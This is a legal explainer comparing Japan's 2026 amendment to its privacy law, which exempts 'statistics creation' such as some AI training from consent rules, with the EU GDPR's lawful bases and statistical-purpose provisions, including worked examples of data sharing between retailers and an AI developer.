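# Japan's 2026 consent exemption for AI training compared with the EU's GDPR

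## What changed in Japan, and how the two laws use consent

In July 2026 Japan's parliament, the Diet, amended the country's general privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). The amendment, which is not yet in force, allows businesses to collect and share certain personal data without consent if they use the data only for "statistics creation". This legal category covers analysing large amounts of information to produce findings that are not about any individual, and it includes some training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allows AI training without consent, but the developer has to justify the training, usually as a "legitimate interest", and answer to regulators and to people who object.

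Both laws cover information about an identifiable person, such as a name with an address, or a purchase history filed under a customer number if the shop can look up whose number it is. The GDPR calls all such information "personal data". Japan's APPI calls it "personal information" and uses "personal data" only for the part that a business keeps in a searchable database. Both laws also have a stricter category for sensitive information. The APPI's "special care-required personal information" includes medical history, creed, race and criminal record. Article 9 of the GDPR lists what counts as "special category data".

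The APPI dates from 2003, and the GDPR has applied since 2018. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes the APPI as closer to the European model of one comprehensive law than to the American mix of sector and state rules, though not identical to the GDPR. The APPI also binds foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan while selling them goods or services, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information*.

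A single national body, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), enforces the APPI. In the EU, each member state has its own data protection regulator, and these regulators agree on common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), a BUSINESS LAWYERS interview about the reform, Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Tokyo, said the PPC had about 240 staff and doubted that so few people could catch every violation.

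### Where Japanese law required consent

Japanese law has never generally required consent for using personal data. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), a business may generally collect and use personal information without consent if it specifies a purpose and notifies people of it. For example, an online shop might tell customers that it will use their order data to ship purchases and develop recommendation software. Under the old law, the shop could already train a model on that data without their consent. Much commercial AI training fits this description, so headlines saying that Japan has "dropped" consent can mislead.

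Article 18 of the APPI requires consent when a business uses personal information beyond the stated purpose. If the shop's notice had mentioned only parcels and billing, the shop would have needed either fresh consent or one of the listed exceptions to train a model.

Article 20(2) requires consent before a business acquires special care-required personal information, again with exceptions. This was awkward for AI developers, because software that copies text from the web in bulk ("scraping") also collects information about people's illnesses, convictions and beliefs. In June 2023 the PPC issued a warning about this to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (Watanabe [渡邉], 2026), a law firm's report on the Diet debates, summarises the warning. OpenAI was not to acquire sensitive information without consent. It was to try to keep such information out of what it collected,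 reduce whatever got in as soon as it could, and delete or de-identify anything it still found before building a training dataset. Nobody seems to have expected OpenAI to ask each person for consent, and in practice the rule worked as a duty to filter out sensitive information.

Article 27(1) covers third-party provision, the APPI's term for handing personal data to another organisation. A hospital or bank that wanted to give its records to an AI developer needed the consent of each person in them, unless an exception applied. It could instead hire the developer as a contractor, which the act does not treat as a third party. But a contractor may use the records only for the client's task, so it may not train its own general-purpose model on them or combine them with other clients' records, which AI developers often want to do.

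Uga thinks these rules most constrained the companies that took them seriously. Developers can hardly keep sensitive information out of scraped data, Uga said, and they can't realistically ask everyone concerned for consent, so the conscientious ones held back. The rule requiring consent for sharing data with third parties also constrained developers, because training a model takes more data than most companies hold.

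The amendment removes the need for consent when a business acquires sensitive information that is already public or provides personal data to a third party, if the sole purpose is to create statistics and the parties meet conditions on publicity and reuse. For third-party provision, it also sets aside the purpose limit in Article 18. Watanabe (渡邉, 2026), in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a guide to the final act, stresses that only the permission to acquire is limited to public information, so the permission to share can cover an unpublished medical record.

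### Consent as one of six grounds in the GDPR

The GDPR has a different structure. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data, including uses that Japanese law leaves to notice alone. There are six:

- the person has consented;
- the use is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps the person has requested before a contract;
- a legal obligation makes it necessary;
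- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, in practice usually their life;
- it is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority;
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the organisation or of a third party, unless the individual's interests or rights outweigh them.

The regulation does not rank consent above the other five legal bases, but it sets strict conditions for consent. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose and with adequate information, and they may withdraw it at any time. A developer that scrapes the web has no relationship with the people whose words it collects and no practical way to meet these conditions, which is one reason why the legitimate interests basis matters so much in Europe.

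Both laws therefore require consent in some cases and not in others. For data that a business has collected itself, the old Japanese law was already more permissive than the GDPR. If the online shop were in France, telling customers about its plans would not be enough. It would also need a lawful basis for training on its order records, and if it chose legitimate interests, it would have to weigh its own interest against its customers' interests.

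The APPI was in one respect stricter than the GDPR on data sharing. The GDPR has no separate consent rule for passing data to another company. Like any other use, the transfer needs a lawful basis, which can be legitimate interests. The APPI, as A&O Shearman note, has no equivalent of that basis for third-party provision, so a Japanese company that fitted none of the exceptions needed consent. The 2026 amendment removes this obstacle for statistics creation, but it does not adopt the European starting point, which Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, describes as the question of what legal ground supports the processing. A Japanese company will have to show that what it is doing is statistics creation and that it has met the conditions, but not that its interest in a model outweighs the interests of the people in the data.

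| What the business does | APPI before the amendment | APPI as amended, for statistics creation | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ordinary data it collected itself, within the stated purpose | No consent; specify the purpose and give notice | No change | Any of the six lawful bases |
| Uses data for a new purpose | Consent, with exceptions (Art. 18) | Purpose limit lifted for third-party provision | A compatible purpose, consent, or a specific law |
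| Acquires sensitive data | Consent, with exceptions (Art. 20(2)) | No consent if the data is already public | A lawful basis plus an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent |
| Hands data to another organisation | Consent, with exceptions (Art. 27(1)) | No consent | Any of the six lawful bases |

The same act also widens the exceptions to Articles 18, 20(2) and 27(1) for purposes unrelated to AI. A business will not need consent where the circumstances make it clear that the use is not against the person's will and does not harm their rights. A common example is a booking site that passes a guest's details to the hotel. In Europe this would rest on the contract basis, so the two laws will be closer than before in everyday dealings of this sort. The old exceptions for protecting life, health or property applied only where consent was difficult to obtain. They will also apply where there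 are reasonable grounds for not seeking it.

### Why the government wanted the change

The amendment came out of the review that the APPI undergoes every three years. The PPC began this round in November 2023 and set out its conclusions on 9 January 2026 in its reform policy, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針*. The PPC reconsidered how far individuals need to be involved, based on whether a use of data affects their rights and interests. It reasoned that consent is unnecessary when data is used only to produce statistics. A footnote adds that this includes AI development that can be classified as producing statistics.

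By then the Cabinet had been pressing for legislation for some months. In the economic programme it adopted in June 2025, it called for a virtuous circle between data and AI, supported by an amended APPI. In the health and medical data chapter of its regulatory reform plan of the same day, it told the PPC to reconsider consent for analyses that yield only general results not linked to particular individuals. The Cabinet went further in its AI plan of December 2025, naming smoother AI development as a reason to amend the act. Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* (2026) attributes the revision to intensifying global competition in AI.

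*AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more practical explanation from the PPC's secretariat. The secretariat says that businesses increasingly want to pool and analyse data held by several companies, and that statistics with no link to individuals pose little risk to anyone's rights. This argument concerns the results of the analysis more than the data that goes into it, which was the subject of most of the opposition in the Diet.

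The act makes data easier to use but also strengthens oversight, a combination Watanabe describes as opening the entrance while strengthening the exit. It introduces the first financial penalties that the PPC can impose itself, along with new rules on children's data and facial recognition.

### The vote and the timetable

The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026 and sent it to the Diet the same day. In a lower house committee on 12 May, members asked whether unpublished medical histories that included names could be shared without consent. The government confirmed that they could, but only for creating statistics, and that the recipients could be public bodies, companies or sole proprietors.

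The lower house passed the bill on 26 May. According to Jiji Press, the two governing parties, the Liberal Democratic Party and the Japan Innovation Party, voted for it, as did the opposition Democratic Party for the People. The Centrist Reform Alliance and Sanseito voted against it. The Alliance objected that personal information could reach a very wide range of recipients and that the bill did too little about misuse, while Sanseito cited concerns about digital sovereignty and economic security.

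In the upper house, the dispute narrowed to sensitive data. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and a smaller group, Okinawa no Kaze, proposed excluding special care-required information from the exemption. The committee rejected the amendment on 8 July and approved the government's text. The full house passed the bill into law two days later. According to *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), a Jiji report carried by Tuoi Tre News, the governing coalition, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted for the bill. The Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists voted against it.

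Committees in both houses attached nonbinding resolutions of 14 points each, which put pressure on the PPC as it writes the detailed rules. The lower house resolution urges against reading "statistics creation" so restrictively that its scope shrinks. But the upper house resolution, adopted later, asks only for a proper interpretation in keeping with the GDPR and other foreign laws. It adds that the safeguards should take into account the risk of AI models identifying people or inferring sensitive facts about them.

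The government promulgated the act on 17 July 2026 as Act No. 56 of 2026. Some provisions, mainly on criminal penalties, start on 17 January 2027. The main provisions, the statistics exemption among them, start on a date that the Cabinet has still to choose, no later than 16 July 2028. (A&O Shearman give 17 July as the last day. Watanabe arrives at the 16th because the two years include the day of promulgation.)

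Several English-language reports dated the law months too early. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Amends APPI to Allow AI Training on Sensitive Data Without Consent* says the Diet enacted it on 14 April 2026, and ThreatCluster's *Japan Eases Data Protection Laws to Boost AI Development*, a digest of a story in The Register, says organisations were already free to use the data that month. In April the Cabinet had only approved a bill and submitted it to the Diet, as Tanaka and Wachi's *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments* correctly reported, and neither house had yet voted. The mistake could be expensive, because a company that relies on the exemption to share patient records or gather sensitive data is still subject to the old consent rules until the main provisions start.

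The new rules are also incomplete, because the act leaves it to the PPC to specify which activities qualify and what the parties must publish. On 1 October 2026 the PPC's secretariat presented a 53-page draft on these points, the second in a series. According to Rijo, the secretariat phrased each proposal as a question for the commission and gave no starting date.

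## When AI training counts as making statistics

The amendment waives consent only for statistics creation, so its effect on AI depends largely on what that category covers. Article 2(13) of the amended APPI defines the category without mentioning AI, and it covers more than compiling statistics in the ordinary sense. For example, public bodies could already disclose personal information for "making statistics", and the PPC secretariat's draft of 1 October 2026 notes that the amendment extends this exception to everything in the new category.

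Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (渡邉, 越田, 2026) give the bill's definition of making statistics almost word for word in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, a law firm's analysis of what the bill would mean for generative AI. A business must extract information about the elements of a large body of information, and classify, compare or otherwise analyse it. The result must be information about the trends or properties of the whole body, not about an individual. The work must also be of a type that PPC rules specify as posing little risk to people's rights and interests.

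### The five elements

Watanabe divides the definition into five elements and gives an example on each side of the line.

| Element | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A large body of information | Purchasing trends among 100,000 people | Judging one person's creditworthiness |
| Extraction, classification, comparison or other analysis | Sorting records by age group or region | Compiling a profile of a person |
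| A result about trends or properties | Patterns of disease or spending | Inferring one person's medical history |
| A result that is not information about an individual | A statistical table or a general-purpose AI model | A score or rating for a person |
| Little risk to rights and interests, as specified in PPC rules | Anonymous statistical analysis | Analysis for discrimination, selection or solicitation |

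The definition sets no minimum for a "large" body of information. Watanabe and colleagues take the word to exclude evaluating a few people one by one. That reading is arguable, since ten years of location records from one person's phone is also a lot of information. But a business analysing those records would still not meet the definition, because it would be producing information about an individual.

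The description of the analysis closely resembles one in Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which lets AI developers use protected works for "information analysis". It would therefore be hard to argue that training a model falls outside that description.

Most disputes are likely to be about the result of the analysis. Supporters of the law mean this result when they call statistics creation "non-identifying", but the data used to produce it may include names, addresses and diagnoses. In the Diet, the government said it would not limit in advance which personal information businesses could share under the exemption, and would not require them to process it first. Watanabe reports that the government's reason was that much of the data is unstructured, and cleaning all of it would burden hospitals and other suppliers.

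However, a supplier may not carelessly include names that the recipient plainly does not need and that are easy to remove. A hospital would presumably have to delete the name column from a spreadsheet of test results, but might be able to leave the names in thousands of discharge letters. The government also indicated that the detailed rules and guidelines would steer businesses towards removing or masking identities before training.

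This makes the exemption quite different from anonymisation. Companies could already share records without consent if they first anonymised them to the APPI's standard, but Watanabe and colleagues point out that anonymising costs money and loses information. The exemption lets companies share records with the detail intact and relies on how the recipient uses them.

A result can look like a statistic and still not qualify for the exemption. If a table shows one case of a rare disease in a village of 300 people, the neighbours may well know whose it is. Watanabe lists tables with such small counts among the outputs that will remain hard to justify under the exemption.

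The same list includes matching one person's records across several services, which could matter more to AI developers. Businesses that pool their data, as the secretariat wants to let them, often do so to connect records about the same person. To find out whether a drug causes falls, for example, a researcher might match a pharmacy's prescriptions with a hospital's admissions, patient by patient. The finding would be general, but the researcher would have created a detailed file on each patient. If the PPC shares Watanabe's view, businesses will be able to pool their datasets but not link the records of individual people, and the exemption will be much less useful for medical research. Under the definition, only the final result matters, which seems to favor medical researchers, but the PPC could still exclude such matching when it specifies which activities are low-risk.

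### From pre-training to individual predictions

Creating statistics can include AI development, but Watanabe and colleagues warn that a whole project does not qualify just because it involves AI. They advise developers to check separately whether each stage meets the definition. A stage that falls outside it can still be lawful, but the business has to rely on the ordinary rules on purpose and consent instead of the exemption.

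Pre-training a general language model has the best claim to count as making statistics. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model learns grammar, common patterns of language and general knowledge. Watanabe and colleagues think this stage will probably count as statistics creation because it doesn't produce information about particular people. Producing such information is not the aim, but general knowledge includes facts about people, and a finished model can often reproduce some of them. How far this undermines the claim depends on whether a trained model still contains personal data, which is a separate dispute.

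Whether fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, counts as making statistics depends on the data. Teaching a model the general vocabulary of accounting or medicine may fall within the definition, but a developer that trains an assistant on a single customer's emails and purchases to predict what she wants is producing something about her. Watanabe and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they rate highly. Training on anonymised ratings of general quality may qualify, but learning a particular person's preferences probably does not.

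Some systems use personal records without training on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model. If a doctor asks about a patient's allergies, the system retrieves that patient's file and the model answers from it. This doesn't involve finding trends in a large body of information, and the answer is about one person. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such processing needs a different legal justification, as does processing personal information that a user types into a prompt. For a clinic, that justification could be the purpose it gave patients when it collected their records. A developer that received those records under the exemption could not put them in the search database, because the exemption requires that the recipient's only purpose be creating statistics.

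Scoring job applicants does not count as making statistics. The government told the Diet that scoring individuals, or reusing the data for personalised advertising or sales, is by definition not statistics creation. It is less clear whether training a scoring model counts. Suppose 50 employers give a developer the records of 300,000 past employees, and the developer trains a model to find which features of a CV go with good performance. The model describes correlations across the whole group, and produces information about an individual only later, when an employer feeds in a new applicant's CV. On a literal reading of the definition, the training could therefore qualify as statistics creation.

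Watanabe appears to take a stricter view. He classifies an AI system that scores applicants as outside the exemption in principle, without separating its training from its use. He also gives selection as an example of a purpose that is not low-risk. Watanabe and colleagues say that a developer who collected data for pre-training and then used it to build a model for screening applicants or deciding on credit would very probably exceed the permitted purpose. That argument rests partly on the change of plan, so it leaves open whether a developer could build a screening model after announcing one from the start.

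Predicting a named patient's risk raises the same problem. A model might learn from a million past patients which combinations of test results tend to precede a stroke, and a hospital might then use it to tell a patient that her risk is high. That prediction is information about her, so the hospital needs some other justification for making it, such as her treatment. Watanabe says only that AI which estimates people's health risks and shows them the result needs careful examination, which is milder than his verdict on applicant scoring. Both systems apply a general pattern to one person, so the difference presumably comes from the requirement that the activity pose little risk to people's rights.

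If a model's intended use decides whether its training qualifies, the exemption will not cover much of the predictive AI that hospitals, banks and employers want to buy. If training is judged separately from use, the exemption will cover the training of almost any model that does not itself reveal information about individuals, and people will have to rely on other rules for protection against how companies use it. The second, more literal reading fits the text of the definition better, since the test is what information the activity creates. But the definition also lets the PPC exclude risky activities, and nothing in it prevents the commission from considering foreseeable uses.

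### What the PPC has drafted

The PPC has used much the same wording since the idea first took shape. A footnote in its discussion paper of 5 February 2025, *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について*, covers AI development that "can be classified as" statistics creation. The PPC later repeated the footnote in its reform policy. The wording is circular because it doesn't specify which AI development can be classified this way. The October 2026 draft repeats the phrase.

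In August 2026, after the Diet had left the question to it, the commission said that it would set the conditions for statistical uses, including AI training, in its own regulations, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026). The October draft gives a fuller picture of what it has in mind. In its diagrams of the exemption, the secretariat describes statistics creation as making AI models or statistics that have no link to specific individuals, by a business with proper arrangements to:

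- prevent use of the data for other purposes;
- prevent unlawful provision to third parties;
- keep the data secure and stop anyone from restoring the original data;
- delete data it no longer needs.

These arrangements mostly concern how a developer runs its business rather than the model it makes. Two companies could train identical models on identical data, and only the one with proper controls would count as creating statistics. This helps regulators, who can inspect a deletion policy more easily than the inside of a neural network. But if sound arrangements are part of the definition, a company without them may never have qualified for the exemption, and any sharing it did without consent may have been unlawful from the start.

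The safeguard against restoring the original data could be the most demanding of the four. It might only prohibit staff from reversing the masking of names in a dataset. But a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and if the PPC regards this as restoration, developers would have to test their models for it. The resolutions in both houses of the Diet suggest a duty of this kind, because they call for reliable measures to prevent anyone from identifying people by matching the results against other information.

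The secretariat plans to specify the low-risk types of statistics and AI development in commission rules, and to explain them, with examples, in guidelines and a Q&A. Rijo notes that the commission will take up the guidelines at later meetings. Even after the rules are final, a company planning a stroke-prediction model may therefore have to wait for the guidelines to learn whether its training qualifies.

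Both houses also asked for consistency with the GDPR, and the upper house asked for it specifically in interpreting what counts as creating statistics. The PPC does not have to copy European law, but if it follows the upper house's request, the GDPR's treatment of statistics is the obvious guide.

### Statistical purposes under the GDPR

The GDPR has special rules for processing personal data for "statistical purposes". Recital 162, in the regulation's preamble, describes these as collecting and processing personal data for surveys or to produce statistical results. As in Japan, the input data may identify people, but the result must be aggregate data, not personal data. The recital also says that nobody may use the result or the underlying personal data to support measures or decisions about a particular person.

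Article 2(13) of the APPI has no such clause about decisions. Its test depends on the information that an activity creates, whereas the European test also depends on how people later use that information. Under the European test, the training in the case of the 50 employers would not be statistical, even if the developer's model contained only general correlations, because the model's purpose would be to help decide whom to hire. The stroke model would also fail if hospitals meant to use it to decide how to treat individual patients. A model that predicts how many umbrellas each branch of a shop will sell next week could pass both tests.

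Processing that counts as statistical gets several advantages. The most important is more freedom to reuse data. Article 5(1)(b) normally stops an organisation from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but reuse for statistics is not considered incompatible if the organisation applies the safeguards in Article 89. A French retailer that collected addresses to deliver parcels could therefore analyse them to see where demand is growing. The GDPR also allows longer storage of data kept solely for statistics, and lets EU or national law limit some individual rights where those rights would seriously impair the statistical work.

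Article 89 requires technical and organisational measures, in particular to minimise the use of personal data. These may include pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. If the organisation can achieve its purpose with data that no longer identify anyone, it must do so. The Japanese government has so far declined to impose a general duty of this kind on suppliers, although the PPC's rules may bring the two systems closer.

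A commercial motive does not by itself prevent data processing from counting as statistical. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, issued under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulators said that statistical purposes could include market research with big data. But AI developers in Europe have generally relied on legitimate interests rather than the rules for statistics.

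The GDPR's statistical rules do not supply a lawful basis for processing. Article 5(1)(b) covers only whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Recital 50 suggests that an organisation may continue to rely on its original basis when the purposes are compatible, though lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Recital 50 is little help to a developer that scrapes the web or obtains records from someone else. That developer is collecting the data for the first time, so it has no earlier basis to rely on and must find one in Article 6.

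The ban on using results in decisions about individuals is at least as serious an obstacle for general-purpose models. People use chatbots to assess CVs, draft school reports and summarise medical notes, and a developer can hardly promise that its model will never support a decision about anyone. France's regulator, the CNIL, is stricter still. It says in its guidance on AI development that using statistical methods is not enough to give a project a statistical purpose, because the project must aim to produce aggregate data for its own sake. Most developers train models to build a working product rather than to produce such data.

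Article 9 of the GDPR allows sensitive ("special category") data to be used for statistical purposes only under an EU or national law that provides suitable protection. A developer working across the EU would have to find such a law for each country, and laws written for official statistics or public health research may not cover a commercial model.

In Japan, by contrast, whether AI training counts as creating statistics largely determines whether companies can share personal data for it without consent. If the retailer with the umbrella forecast were in Osaka, it could give purchase records to an AI company without its customers' consent, once both companies had met the conditions on publication and contracts. In Lyon, the same forecast might count as statistical, but the retailer would still need a lawful basis for sharing the records, and the AI company would need one for using them.

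## The conditions for using data without consent in Japan

A business whose work counts as statistics creation still has to meet the conditions in Article 30-2 of the amended APPI. These differ somewhat depending on whether the business is collecting sensitive information that is already public or sharing data with another organisation. In both cases, the business must make a public announcement and use the data only as announced. Watanabe points out that if two companies share data without that announcement, they lose the exemption and may be breaking the ordinary consent rule in Article 27(1).

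### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

The first four paragraphs of Article 30-2 cover methods such as web scraping. They apply only to special care-required information, because businesses could already collect ordinary personal information from the web without consent.

The information must be public when it is collected. Watanabe's guide to the final act gives as examples an illness someone mentions in a public profile and a belief reported in a newspaper or published interview, so the person concerned need not have published the information. Information from a closed database does not qualify, even if the same fact is public elsewhere, so developers need to know where they got each item. It is less clear what happens if someone steals a religious group's membership list and posts it online. The list is then public in the ordinary sense, but a developer who knowingly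 collected it might still breach the act's separate bans on improper acquisition and improper use.

The business must need the information for statistics creation, or to supply it to someone else for that purpose, and must have no other purpose. A company that scrapes a forum both to train a language model and to find sales leads fails this test, however small the sales project is.

Before collecting anything, the business must publish its name, the statistics or model it intends to create, and any other details that the PPC's rules require. It must keep this notice up for as long as it holds the information, including copies and processed versions. It must announce any change of plans beforehand, but it can announce a new company name promptly afterwards. Watanabe expects a notice to identify the sources of the data, the kinds of information involved, any plans to share it and a contact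 point. Keeping the notice accurate could be burdensome for developers of generative AI, who often change their training data and intended uses partway through a project.

The notice also limits what the business may do. A developer that has announced a general language model can use the same information to build a tool for sorting insurance complaints only if it first updates the notice and the new project also counts as statistics creation. Watanabe adds that a company would breach the limit by moving data from its research team to its sales team, even though the data never leaves the company.

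The business may not pass the information on, apart from narrow exceptions such as legal obligations. However, if it announced from the start that it was collecting the information to supply to others, it may supply it under the sharing rules described below. A specialist scraping company could therefore supply an AI developer, but that developer could not use the exemption to supply another developer. Paragraph 14 applies the act's usual duties on security and on supervising staff and contractors.

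Scraped text mixes ordinary and sensitive information, and these limits apply only to the sensitive information. A developer that cannot separate the two will probably have to apply the limits to the whole dataset. It could instead try to filter out the sensitive information, as the PPC told OpenAI to do in 2023. Watanabe doubts that the exemption will make filtering unnecessary. He sees the planned rules as a continuation of the 2023 warning and advises developers to prepare to remove or mask sensitive information before training.

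### Sharing data with another organisation

The rules on sharing start at paragraph 5 of Article 30-2 and cover data that was never public. The recipient may be a business or a public body, and a recipient outside Japan must also have approved protections in place. Article 31-3 extends the scheme to what the APPI calls "personally referable information", which Rijo explains as data that does not identify anyone by itself, such as cookie IDs and browsing histories. If the recipient can link a browsing history to a named customer, similar restrictions apply to what it does with the linked data.

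The exclusive-purpose requirement applies to the recipient. A shop that shares its order records with a developer can keep using its own copy for deliveries and refunds, but the developer may use the records it receives only for statistics creation. Even if the records contain sensitive information, the developer does not need separate consent to acquire it.

Before the transfer, both organisations must publish their names and the intended statistics creation. They must also agree in writing that they are making the transfer under Article 30-2(5), and an electronic document is enough.

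The recipient must keep the notice posted for as long as it holds the data, and may use the data only as the notice describes. It can change the described use only if the supplier also announces the change in advance, which in effect gives the supplier a veto over new uses.

The recipient may not pass the data on to third parties, including copies and partly processed data. It can hire contractors, such as a cloud computing provider, but must supervise them. These limits do not apply to the finished statistics, because the APPI does not cover information that has no link to individuals. Whether they apply to a finished AI model depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

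### The public web page and the contract

The act leaves the form of the announcement to the PPC. In its October 2026 draft, the PPC's secretariat calls for publication to be highly transparent and searchable. According to Rijo, the draft would put each data-sharing deal on a single web page that names both parties and that search engines can read. A company could not disclose the deal only through a line in a general privacy policy about "possible sharing with partners". In several questions, the secretariat also invites the commission to add items, so the list of required details may grow.

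Nobody has to notify the people in the data individually, so for most of them this page would be the only way to find out. If the page is searchable, a customer could find it by searching for her supermarket's name together with "statistics creation", but few people will think to do that. Both houses of the Diet seem to have recognized the problem, since their resolutions ask the PPC to publish information about these projects itself. The upper house also wants the PPC to monitor companies' notices, including those of foreign companies. Watanabe takes this to mean that the PPC will have to keep some kind of list, and that a notice on a company's own site will not be enough. A central list would make the announcement far more useful, because people could look up all the companies they deal with in one place.

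The statutory requirement for the contract is very thin. It must make clear that the parties are using the exemption, and Baker McKenzie, in a summary of the bill, advised companies to review their agreements and add explicit wording to that effect. The act does not list any other terms. In a diagram in its draft, the secretariat adds that it is "desirable" for the parties to confirm and record three things:

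- the content of the statistics or model that the recipient plans to make;
- the data fields it needs for this;
- the arrangements it has made to protect the data and prevent other uses.

In PPC guidance, "desirable" normally marks a recommendation, and a business does not break the law merely by ignoring it. But a supplier would be unwise to ignore this one. In the upper house debate, members asked about a supplier whose partner promises to develop AI within the exemption and then secretly builds profiles of individuals. The government replied that a supplier who had relied only on the partner's promise would not have exercised due care and could face a surcharge. Watanabe recommends getting the recipient's plans in writing, reserving a right to audit, and checking after the transfer that the recipient is doing what the notice describes.

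### Removing names before sharing

The opposition's main objection was that companies could share records with names still attached. In the lower house, members of the Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly asked for a rule requiring suppliers to delete names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026), reported in *「統計特例」に懸念の声* that the objection came up again at an upper house hearing on 19 June 2026, where some expert witnesses opposed the exemption.

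The government refused. Its narrower ban covers carelessly including names that are plainly unneeded and easy to delete. The ban rests on Article 30-2(5), which allows sharing only when the recipient needs to handle the information to create statistics. According to Watanabe's report on the debates, a supplier who breaks the ban is sharing the data unlawfully. The government also plans to require the recipient, through PPC rules, to have measures for deleting unneeded fields as it works.

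The secretariat's draft reduces the supplier's duty to three points in a diagram. A supplier may not share data if it carries a high risk of harm, if the statistics creation does not require it, and if deleting it is not technically difficult. The secretariat seems to mean that all three must be true. For a shop sharing its sales records, the results might look like this:

| Data | High risk? | Unneeded? | Easy to delete? | Result |
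|---|---|---|---|---|
| A column of customers' phone numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | The shop must remove it |
| Names inside thousands of free-text complaints | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | The shop may be able to leave them in |
| Which checkout each customer used | No | Yes | Yes | The shop may leave it in |
| Postcodes, for a forecast by district | Perhaps | No | Yes | The shop may leave them in |

The free-text complaints are the difficult case. Software that finds and masks names in text is widely available and improving, so suppliers will find it harder each year to argue that deletion is technically difficult. But the software misses some names and costs money to run and check. The protection the rule gives will depend on how much error and expense the PPC expects suppliers to accept.

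The GDPR is stricter on this point. Its data minimisation principle, in Article 5(1)(c), requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, with no exception for low-risk fields. A French shop would have to leave out the checkout column too, unless it was necessary for the forecast.

Both the government and the secretariat apply the necessity requirement to particular fields, but it could also be applied to whether the recipient needs the records at all. In federated learning, for example, each company trains the model on its own computers and sends the developer only the resulting changes to the model. If this works as well as pooling the records, the developer arguably does not need to receive them. The government discussed such privacy-enhancing technologies in the Diet, but as security measures it wanted to encourage. If the PPC went further and allowed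 sharing only as a last resort, that would be hard to reconcile with the lower house's request not to interpret the exemption narrowly.

### Three retailers and an AI developer

Suppose a supermarket chain, a drugstore chain and a convenience store chain in Osaka want to predict how much of each product each district will buy next week. An AI developer offers to train a forecasting model on the loyalty-card records of all three.

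Deleting the names usually doesn't stop the chains' records from being personal data, as Watanabe explains in *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法*, a guide to services that pool data from several companies. Under the APPI, this depends on whether the supplier can identify the customers. If the supermarket can easily match the records to its own customer database, they are still personal data when it hands them over, even if the developer can't tell whose they are. The chains would therefore need consent or an exception. Asking millions of cardholders for consent is impractical, and those who agreed might shop differently from those who didn't, which would make the forecasts less accurate.

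Once the new provisions are in force, the chains could use the exemption. They would first check that the project counts as statistics creation. A forecast of green tea sales by district should qualify, provided the PPC's rules include this type of AI development.

The chains then decide which fields to share. The developer needs the date, shop, product and quantity, and perhaps the customer's age group. It doesn't need names, phone numbers or street addresses, and since each of these has its own column, the chains have to delete them. The card number is harder to judge because it could improve the forecast by showing, for example, that the same person buys cat food every three weeks. But Watanabe lists analysis of how often each individual buys things among the uses unlikely to qualify, so the cautious choice is to remove the card numbers too.

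Each chain then signs an agreement with the developer stating that the transfer is under Article 30-2(5), and keeps a record of the planned model, the fields and the developer's safeguards. If the PPC adopts the secretariat's proposal, each deal would presumably get its own web page. The supermarket's page would name the supermarket and the developer and describe a model for forecasting demand by product and district. The chains may send the data only after the paperwork and announcements are complete.

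The developer can now combine the three sets of records and train one model on them. If Watanabe is right that the exemption does not cover matching individuals across services, the developer is not allowed to identify which supermarket customers also shop at the drugstore. The model could learn that sales of cold medicine and instant soup rise in the same week, but not whether the same people buy both.

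A few months later, the developer wants to build a second model to predict how many staff each shop needs. This is probably statistics creation too, but the notices cover only demand for products, so the developer and each chain must announce the change before work starts. If the convenience store chain refuses, the developer must leave its records out. The drugstore chain then asks for a list of customers likely to respond to a coupon for cold medicine. The developer must refuse, whatever the notices contain, because targeting individuals is not statistics creation.

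When the developer no longer needs the records, it deletes them. It cannot sell them or lend them to another AI company. It can keep the forecasting model and sell it, even to a rival supermarket, if the model holds no information about individuals.

This last step may be contentious, because Watanabe lists reusing data for AI training, or to improve the recipient's own services, among the uses that the exemption is unlikely to allow. He must be right if the notice describes only a market report and the developer also trains a model without disclosing it. But AI development can itself be statistics creation, and Article 30-2 does not require the recipient to work for the supplier's benefit. The text therefore seems to permit the developer to train a model of its own if the chains and the developer announce this from the start.

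### Hiring a contractor instead

The three chains could also hire the developer to do the analysis for them. Outsourcing already needs no consent, but working for the chains would change what the developer may do with the records.

| | Outsourcing | Statistics exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the developer | Contractor for each chain | Independent recipient |
| Public announcement | Not required | Required from both sides |
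| Written agreement | A contract that sets out the work | Must state that the exemption applies |
| Supervision by the chains | Required | Not required |
| Purpose | The client's task | The statistics creation announced |
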